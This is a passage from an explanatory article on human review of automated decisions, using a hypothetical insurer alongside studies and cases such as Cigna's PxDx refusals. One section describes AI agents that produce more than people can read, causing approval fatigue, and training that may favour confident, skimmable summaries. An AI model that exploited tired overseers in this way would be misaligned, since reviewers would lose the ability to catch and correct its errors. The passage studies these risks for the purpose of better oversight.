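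A company can also catch more errors by giving up most of the automation. In a triage test with Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) combined the language model's output with other estimates of uncertainty. The share of errors that went to review rose from about 68 to 87 percent, but the share of cases decided automatically fell from 51–59 percent to about 21 percent. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that inspects industrial surfaces for defects and automates even less. Its developers picked a threshold of 0.90 by trial during prototyping. The system sent 237 of 270 test cases to people, who would have found two errors among them. At the insurer's prices, those reviews would cost $1,422 and save $400.

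Neither number includes the mistakes that remain after review. Chatrath and colleagues therefore measure the reliability of the whole arrangement as

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*ₕ,

where *c* is coverage, *a* is accuracy on the cases decided automatically, and *a*ₕ is accuracy on the cases people review. If the insurer's reviewers catch 70 percent of the 108 errors they see, about 32 remain. Adding the 92 that nobody saw gives 124 wrong decisions a day, a reliability of 98.8 percent.

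Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They assumed that reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time and set a target of 76 percent accuracy for agent and reviewers combined. Alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But to meet the target, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values. No usable threshold fell between them, so people would have had to review every case to meet the target.

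The same experiment shows that a threshold which just meets its target on past cases will often miss it on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds on half the cases and tested them on the other half, requiring statistical confidence that each target had been met. Only 46 percent of the thresholds passed when the researchers aimed exactly at the target, compared with 95 percent when they aimed five points above it. Using more labelled cases to set the threshold also helps. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model grades answers and sends those it is unsure about to GPT-6. When the number of labelled cases rose from 96 to 384, the typical share sent to GPT-6 fell from 32 to 13 percent, and the measured risk also fell.

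### Does the model know when it is wrong?

The break-even formula assumes that when a model gives a 4 percent chance of error, it is wrong about 4 percent of the time. This match between a model's confidence and its accuracy is called calibration. If the claims model is calibrated, about 74 percent of the claims it scores at 0.74 are valid.

To be useful for choosing cases, a score must be calibrated and also rank right answers above wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a score of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its scores to decide which answers to check. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC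 of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If the answers a model scores at 0.9 are right 70 percent of the time, an engineer can relabel 0.9 as 0.7. Alves and Vermeersch did something similar with their best score and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to 0.6. Relabelling can't fix poor ranking because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. One ready-made decision model in their test had a gap of only 7 points before any correction, but it could automate just 0.2 percent of the work at the 95 percent target.

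Recent measurements of language models are mixed. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models released in 2025 and 2026 to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and give a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* here is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25 percent each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than such a guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. Companies often choose small, cheap models like Flash-Lite for routine work.

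*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a leading model to attempt 87 open problems in mathematics. The model estimated its chance of success at 62 percent on average but solved only 10 percent of the problems. Its estimates were still moderately useful for ranking the problems by how likely it was to solve them, with an AUROC of 0.71. Claims for burst pipes are very different from open problems in mathematics, but a claims model will also meet cases that are much harder than usual for it.

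On the clinical audits, which are closer to office work, AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across the 16 agents and had almost no relation to accuracy. Buying the most accurate model therefore doesn't ensure a good review queue. When confidence scores are this weak, using them to escalate cases may do little better than chance. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested small models that grade answers and pass uncertain cases to a larger one. With one of them, escalating by confidence beat escalating at random by only 1.5 to 5 percentage points. A stronger small model did far better, and on one test it matched the larger model's accuracy of 91.7 percent while passing on only 17 percent of cases.

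An insurer can't easily look these figures up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent model families and found that none reported calibration. They argue that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant tends to damage calibration. One reason is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. An insurer therefore has to measure confidence on its own claims, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

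### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

Suppose some customers install heat pumps, and one leaks over a kitchen floor. In the claims the model learned from, an invoice from a heating engineer nearly always meant routine servicing, which the policy excludes. The model therefore gives the claim a 2 percent chance of being valid. This makes the risk of wrongly refusing it appear lower than even the 3 percent threshold for perfect reviewers, so the system sends the refusal letter without human review.

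Lowering the threshold slightly wouldn't solve the problem, because the score reflects how strongly the claim resembles past refusals and doesn't show that the model's training data had no heat-pump claims. Retraining can also reinforce the mistake. Reviewers correct only the claims they see, so they don't correct the wrongly refused heat-pump claims. If the insurer retrains the model on its own past decisions, the new training data will include those refusals as correct answers.

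Alves and Vermeersch measured this effect by applying their best score to six sets of questions that were not used to train it. With the threshold unchanged, the accuracy of the automated answers fell from 95 to 88 percent, so the error rate more than doubled. They then chose a new threshold that restored 95 percent accuracy, and coverage fell from 62 to 21 percent. Part of the drop occurred because the new questions were harder for the model. A company could choose the new threshold only if it knew the correct answers to the unfamiliar cases, which it usually doesn't.

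Even in an ordinary test, a system can assign high confidence to wrong answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a system for financial questions that sends confident answers straight to the user and uncertain ones to a junior or senior analyst. It labelled 571 answers reliable, but 27 of them (4.7 percent) were wrong, and no analyst would have seen those errors.

One remedy is a separate test for unfamiliarity. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, which escalates cases where a mistake is likely, from novelty rejection, which escalates cases unlike the training data. A novelty test might catch the heat pump if the invoice used words that were rare in the training data, but would miss it if the invoice looked like any other service bill. A fixed rule can also help, for instance by sending a person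 every claim that involves equipment not on a list.

Alves and Vermeersch also recommend that people review some of the high-confidence answers. This finds rare cases slowly. If 20 of the 9,200 automatic decisions each day concern heat pumps and the insurer checks 50 decisions a day at random, it will see a heat-pump claim about once every nine days.

### Unequal effects of a single threshold

A threshold that halves the overall error rate may reduce errors very little for some customers. Suppose 1,000 of the daily claims have invoices in a language other than English, and the model handles those claims worse. The insurer applies the same threshold to everyone, which holds 8 percent of each group for review.

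| Language of invoice | Claims per day | Error rate of all model decisions | Errors held for review | Error rate of automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 1.7% | 95 of 150 | 0.7% |
| Other | 1,000 | 5.0% | 13 of 50 | 4.0% |

The overall error rate among automatic decisions is 1.0 percent, as before. But customers with foreign-language invoices began with three times the error rate of other customers and now have six times. The model is wrong about them more often, and its confidence is less likely to be low when it is wrong, so the threshold catches only 26 percent of the errors in their cases, compared with 63 percent for other customers.

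*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in five datasets of images and text. As the models abstained on more cases, average accuracy rose in all five, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy improved less than the others or became less accurate. On one language task, when the models abstained on the half of cases they were least certain about, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next-worst. On a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell because the model's more confident answers there were more often wrong.

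The cause is often a shortcut in the data. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model trained to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the fluid with a chest tube, so the model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones still waiting for treatment.

Customers from groups that are under-represented in a model's data can also wait for a person more often, because, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes, the model's uncertainty tends to concentrate in those groups. The effect isn't universal. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), software that predicts pupils' answers withheld about a fifth of its predictions. The withheld share was between 19 and 22 percent for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender, but it rose from 15–18 percent in the younger year groups to 22–29 percent in the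 older ones.

An insurer that wants to treat groups equally has to decide what should be equal. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have the same coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. Equal coverage doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. In the invoice example, both groups have 92 percent coverage, but their accuracy differs. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops the alternative, a separate error limit for each group, but a group with a high error rate then gets fewer automatic decisions. The customers in the table would wait longer for a person to read the invoice, which is probably better than a quick wrong refusal if the reviewer can read the language.

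Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained models to be equally accurate across groups before letting them abstain. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. That method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and an insurer may know the language of an invoice but not a customer's ethnicity.

### Thresholds set by the size of the review team

The formula works only if the insurer can hire as many reviewers as the threshold requires. In practice, a manager with 17 reviewers sets the threshold to send them about 800 claims a day. On an ordinary day, this may be close to the threshold the formula gives. After a storm brings in 30,000 claims, the same team can read fewer than 3 in 100, so the system decides claims that a person would have read before the storm.

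With a fixed team, giving reviewers the riskiest claims is still the best use of their time. But people may mistake the threshold for a judgement about risk when it only reflects the budget. An insurer can test for this by having reviewers examine a sample of claims that just missed the queue. If the model was wrong on 8 percent of them and reviewers caught 70 percent of those errors, each review would save $11.20 on average and cost $6. Another reviewer, who could handle 48 such claims a day, would save the insurer about $250 a day after the cost of their time.

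*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018) describes how U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, used software to flag transactions that might involve money laundering. The bank capped the number of alerts according to how many its staff could investigate. For years, it tested the caps by having employees examine transactions just outside them. They regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25 percent of these transactions to the authorities, and sometimes as many as 80 percent. The bank stopped the tests because of these results.

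Staff asked for more resources and lower thresholds. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), issued by the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, the bank instead ended the tests in April 2012. It had about 30 investigators that year and more than $340 billion in assets. Bank officials also hid the caps from its main regulator. Re-examining six months of transactions without the old limits later produced 24,179 additional alerts, which led the bank to file 2,121 reports of suspicious activity. Its parent company agreed to pay a penalty of $528 million.

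## How well people catch errors in the cases they review

Most of the insurer's figures so far are based on the assumption that its reviewers correct 70 percent of the 108 errors in their daily queue. At that rate, about 124 wrong decisions a day remain across all claims, but this total depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewers catch.

| Catch rate | Errors corrected | Errors that survive review | Wrong decisions that day |
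|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 108 | 0 | 92 |
| 90% | 97 | 11 | 103 |
| 70% | 76 | 32 | 124 |
| 30% | 32 | 76 | 168 |
| 0% | 0 | 108 | 200 |

Studies of review systems often assume a rate near the top of this table. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers of patient records would be right 90 percent of the time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in US food benefits, assumes in its main case that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors that software flags.

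Measured rates can be much lower. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. At that rate, the insurer would issue between 164 and 173 wrong decisions a day. Checking messages differs from checking claims, so the figure may not apply to the insurer, but the insurer has no good reason to assume 70 percent either.

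### Experiments with wrong advice

One reason people miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, which researchers first described in aviation. In the best-known medical experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

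| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers could evidently read mammograms, but they were right less than half the time when given a wrong suggestion. The experiment doesn't show how often wrong suggestions mislead readers in a clinic, where a real product would presumably be wrong less often than the 12 times in 40 used here.

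Experience protected readers more in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable when working alone but only 23 percent after seeing the AI's finding. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable with or without the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study can't establish that experts are immune, and the mammography results suggest they aren't.

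People seem to resist wrong advice better once they have committed to an answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's recommendation. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 percent of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in 3.9 percent. The task and counting method were different, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the mammography figures. The cadets' lower rate could reflect training or the kind of person who attends a military academy.

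The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many insurance claims screens probably also make it harder to correct the model than to agree with it. For example, a handler might be able to agree in one click but have to fill in a form and write a reason to overrule it.

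Explanations from the system don't always help reviewers catch its errors. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Other research it cites found that simple explanations reduced overreliance when tasks were hard, so the effect depends on the task. A handler who reads "refused: invoice is for routine servicing" may look no further, even though the heating engineer's invoice was for a burst pipe.

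### Why review weakens in daily work

Experiments last an hour or two, but claims reviewers do the job for years, and most of the decisions they check are correct. According to the EDPS, it is well documented that people who supervise automated systems become less vigilant when errors are rare. A reviewer who reads 48 claims a day from the insurer's risk-selected queue sees six or seven errors. If the claims were selected at random, the reviewer would see about one error a day, or about one every four days if the insurer also bought a model that made a quarter as many errors. Selecting cases by risk therefore saves money and helps reviewers stay alert. A more accurate model may lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, because they see errors less often.

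Some of this inattention is a reasonable response to the work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which looking up a figure takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every line is then worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds 4.5 percent. An AI reviewer that was told the true error rate checked more as the rate rose. That experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but a handler whose manager counts files per hour faces a similar calculation, except that someone else suffers the consequences of a missed error.

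Evidence on the effect of time pressure is unclear. The EDPS cites a study of aviation in which urgency worsened automation bias, while *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes earlier findings as mixed and perhaps dependent on the task. Reviewers may also have too little time to read each case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The researchers didn't report what share of the errors participants caught, so it is unclear whether the preferred methods found more.

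A reviewer who finds an error also needs the authority to correct it. In Poland's scheme for sorting job seekers, advisers could formally override the algorithm's category. According to the EDPS, they had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared questions from their superiors. Reviewers' loyalties also matter. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An insurer's reviewers may similarly be quicker to spot an overpaid claim than a wrongly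 refused one.

Skill fades more slowly, and reviewers may not notice the loss. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the hardest tasks, while removing the practice that would keep them good at those tasks. The radiologists' results suggest that reviewers without that practice would be easier to mislead.

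### Twelve flawed assumptions

In September 2025 the EDPS listed twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers too optimistic, each with an example.

| Assumption | Example of its failure |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
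| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's estimate of the risk of reoffending |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
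| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
| Overseers have the means to override | Polish job advisers lacked time, training and clear guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians did worse with wrong advice and a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a flawed system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM Watson's cancer advice |
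| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a violence risk score |
| Overseers are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television when the car killed a pedestrian |
| Overseers will have the right intentions | Australian welfare staff with volume targets issued debt notices without proper review |

Most of these are single cases chosen because something went wrong, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often. The aircraft and the two cars are also poor guides to office work, where a reviewer usually has minutes rather than seconds. The Polish and Australian examples are much closer to the insurer's situation. In both, staff could have corrected errors, but their employers made doing so difficult or unrewarding.

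### When AI agents produce more than anyone can read

Reviewing an AI agent is harder than reviewing a single score, because the agent may take dozens of steps and an error in any of them can affect the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that overseeing such systems weakens the abilities people need to do it. Agents produce plans, messages and actions faster than a person can read them, and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Because they no longer do the underlying work, they also lose the knowledge to recognise a bad plan.

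If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work when training a model, a tired user's approval counts as much as a careful user's. Training can then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less likely to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment for their position paper, which relies on decades of automation research and newer studies of generative AI. One of the newer studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and another found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The paper also cites programmers' own accounts of boredom and inattention. This evidence makes approval fatigue plausible, but it doesn't show how far a reviewer's catch rate falls after six months, which a business would need to know.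 The feedback loop in training is a hypothesis.

People may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. This difference matters a great deal when an insurer lets agents write to customers, order repairs and move money, though less when a claims reviewer has ten minutes to check a single decision.

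### Overruling a system that was right

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting sound output because it came from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns about both this and automation bias.

Some of the best evidence comes from courts, because American judges often receive an algorithm's recommendation on bail and can override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Overrides can therefore add information the algorithm lacks, but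 few judges in this setting had such information or used it well.

At the insurer, 692 of the 800 claims in the queue have been decided correctly. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1 percent of these, they add about seven errors a day. At 11 percent they add 76, which cancels out the gain from catching 70 percent of the wrong decisions. A manager who urges reviewers to be more sceptical of the model could easily raise both the catch rate and the rate of wrongful overturns. Tracking each reviewer's overrides to find out who resembles the successful 10 percent of judges would be better.

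### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Reviewers may also catch almost no errors because they don't read the cases. In 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check certain claims. The system compared each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it. When they didn't match, the system marked the claim for refusal and a company doctor signed off. Internal documents showed that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 claims.

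Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. According to former executives, a normal review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. Signing refusals in batches removed that cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that doing so would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million.

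One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. He appealed to Cigna and lost, then took the case to an independent reviewer, who found seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the process to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Matching claims against a list is much simpler than using a trained model, but the doctor's role would raise the same questions with either.

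Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that the judge also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, PxDx hadn't evaluated their cases. Two plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under their proposed schedule, they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can cover other patients as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. The California court hasn't yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

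At 1.2 seconds per claim, one employee could sign off on all 10,000 of the hypothetical insurer's daily decisions in three hours and 20 minutes. The company could then report that a person reviews every claim, but 200 of the decisions would still be wrong.

### Can a duty to review make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that allow governments to use algorithms in serious decisions if a person oversees the result. This condition protects the public only if the person can catch the algorithm's mistakes, and Green concludes from the research that people generally can't. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed or controversial tools without having to defend them. When a tool does harm, the agency and its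 vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

The insurer's figures show how this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose its managers choose a model that errs on 4 percent of claims over a more expensive one that errs on 2 percent, because "a person checks the risky ones". If the cheaper model makes twice as many errors in every group of claims, 216 of its wrong decisions go to reviewers each day and 184 take effect without review. Reviewers who catch 70 percent of the errors they see miss about 65, so the insurer issues about 249 wrong decisions a day. The more expensive model would have made 200 without any review.

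Green's claim that people can't do the job is the easiest part of the argument to dispute, because some reviewers do catch some errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control, but argue that it can reduce harm when people can detect errors, know enough to recognise them and can intervene effectively. Employers must also give them enough time and make clear who is responsible for what. Faas and colleagues cite similar requirements from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must have the power to change the outcome, enough information to judge it, control over their own state (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly.

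The two positions are closer than they appear. Green would still allow human review, but he proposes that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should then review and approve both. A list of conditions doesn't answer his objection if companies merely declare that they have met them. Both sides should therefore want companies to measure how well their reviewers catch errors, though they still disagree about whether a company must do so before it switches the system on. Requiring this beforehand seems reasonable when a wrong decision is serious and hard to reverse.

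### Measuring the reviewers

The most direct test is to plant errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes as inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and giving the screener immediate feedback on whether they caught them. This measures attention and also helps maintain it, because a screener who might otherwise wait years to see a real weapon regularly sees fictional ones.

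The insurer could add two invented claims with wrong decisions to each reviewer's daily work. With 17 reviewers, this would take five hours and 40 minutes of reviewing time a day and cost about $200. Over 20 working days, the team would see 680 planted errors. If it caught 70 percent, its true rate would probably lie between 67 and 73 percent. But each reviewer would see only 40, so someone who caught 28 of them could have a true rate from about 55 to 82 percent. After a month, the test would be precise enough to judge the review process but not to rank individual reviewers.

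Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. Seven errors were missed by every system, and he had created all seven by deleting passages. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely his errors resemble those in real papers. An insurer that plants only wrong amounts will not learn whether reviewers notice a missing document.

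Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests comparing how often reviewers miss the system's own errors with how often they miss errors planted independently of it, by dividing the first rate by the second. If reviewers miss 30 percent of the model's real errors but 15 percent of planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the planted test overstates how well they catch real errors. A ratio above 1 is likely when reviewers see the model's decision first, since whatever misled the model can then mislead them too. To find the real errors that reviewers missed, the insurer needs a careful examiner to recheck some reviewed claims without seeing the model's output.

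The time spent on each case is easier to record and can show within a day that people are reviewing cases in name only. A reviewer who averages 40 seconds on claims that need ten minutes isn't reading them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. A long review time is weak evidence of careful review, because a distracted person can leave a file open.

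The override rate is the share of decisions that reviewers change, and it has to be compared with the number of errors they should have found. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. That would be excellent if the system were right 95 percent of the time and officers overruled it only when it was wrong, but alarming if it were right 70 percent of the time. At the insurer, reviewers who catch 70 percent of errors and wrongly overturn 1 percent of correct decisions change about 83 claims a day, or 10 percent of the queue. If they change only 16 claims a day while the queue still contains about 108 errors, they are catching at most 15 percent of them. Overrides could also fall because the model has improved, and planted errors help managers tell which has happened. Managers shouldn't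 set a target for overrides, because reviewers can meet it by overturning good decisions.

The insurer can learn more by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. Suppose a reviewer writes "pay", sees that the model refused the claim, and changes the answer to "refuse". If the claim later proves valid, the insurer has found a case of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this measure, the rate at which wrong system output overturns a correct human judgement. The same records show how often the model's output led a reviewer to correct a mistake. The method takes longer and suits only decisions that can wait a few minutes. It also works less well in a queue selected by risk, because the reviewer already knows that the system flagged the claim. Adding some randomly chosen claims to the queue would make that clue less reliable.

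All these records are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a company could use them to punish slow or independent-minded staff. If reviewers expect that, they will probably protect their scores instead of reporting that the screen is confusing or the queue is too long. The insurer could publish results for the team and use individual results to decide who needs a break or more training.

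When the measured catch rate is too low, organizations often add a second reviewer, which the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle". If both reviewers catch 70 percent of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 91 percent. A second reading of all 800 claims would then cost $4,800 a day and save about $4,500 by correcting about 23 more errors. The gain would be smaller if both reviewers saw the model's decision first, because they would tend to miss the same errors. The insurer would do better to reserve second readings for claims where a mistake costs far more than the average $200, and to hide both the model's decision and the first reviewer's from the second reviewer.

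## Detecting a decline when correct answers are late or missing

The insurer can use planted errors to measure how well its reviewers work, but 9,200 claims a day never reach a reviewer. The figure of 200 model errors a day comes from the model's last test, and the model could have become much worse since then. To measure its current accuracy, the insurer would have to compare recent decisions with the correct answers, which it doesn't have for most of them.

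### Why the answers are missing

Some correct answers arrive late. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5 percent over the next year. The lender must wait until the year is over to compare the number of defaults with the expected five. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait a "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, because the bank waits for customers to report charges they don't recognise, and months to years for insurance claims.

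An organisation can calculate accuracy only for decisions older than the delay in getting correct answers. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calls this limit the label frontier, where a label is the correct answer attached to a case. Suppose the insurer takes 60 working days to find out whether a decision was right. If the model's errors double today from 200 to 400 a day, it will make 12,000 extra errors before the first evidence arrives. Early answers can also mislead. A customer whose claim was wrongly refused may complain within a week, while an overpayment may be discovered only in the annual accounts, so last month's known errors will include too few overpayments.

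Other answers never arrive. A lender doesn't learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, which contain 390,644 applications. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of them and made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644, or 16 percent, ended in default. Had it approved every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2 percent, if all the rejected applicants had repaid, to 89 percent, if none had. Neither extreme is plausible, but a lender can't narrow the range using repayment records alone.

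Routine review used to fill part of this gap. When handlers read every claim, their corrections gave the insurer a second opinion on the model's answers within a day. The 17 remaining reviewers still do this, but only for the 800 riskiest claims, where the model's error rate is more than 13 times its rate on the rest.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in what they mean

Without recent correct answers, the insurer can look for drift, a change after launch in the data the model receives or in how those data relate to the correct answer. Covariate drift is a change in *P*(*x*), the mix of inputs *x*. After a hard winter, for example, a larger share of claims may involve frozen pipes, although what makes such a claim valid has not changed. Concept drift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each correct answer *y* given the inputs. If the insurer stops covering slow leaks, for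 example, it should now refuse a slow-leak claim identical to one it should have paid last month.

Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, such as the fall in the base rate of bad claims described earlier. It can raise the share of refusals that are wrong even though the model stays the same.

A fault in the data can look like drift. If an update to the invoice software makes it read every amount as zero, the inputs change and errors rise, but the relationship between real invoices and valid claims hasn't changed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* points out that the remedy is to repair the data feed, and that adapting the model to the faulty data would be a mistake. An automatic retraining job can't distinguish such a fault from drift unless someone has built in a check for it.

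If a model is fixed and always gives the same output for the same input, only a change in the data can cause a lasting change in its accuracy, as Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) note in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. A company that rents its model can be less sure that the data is the cause, because the vendor may have changed the model.

### The population stability index

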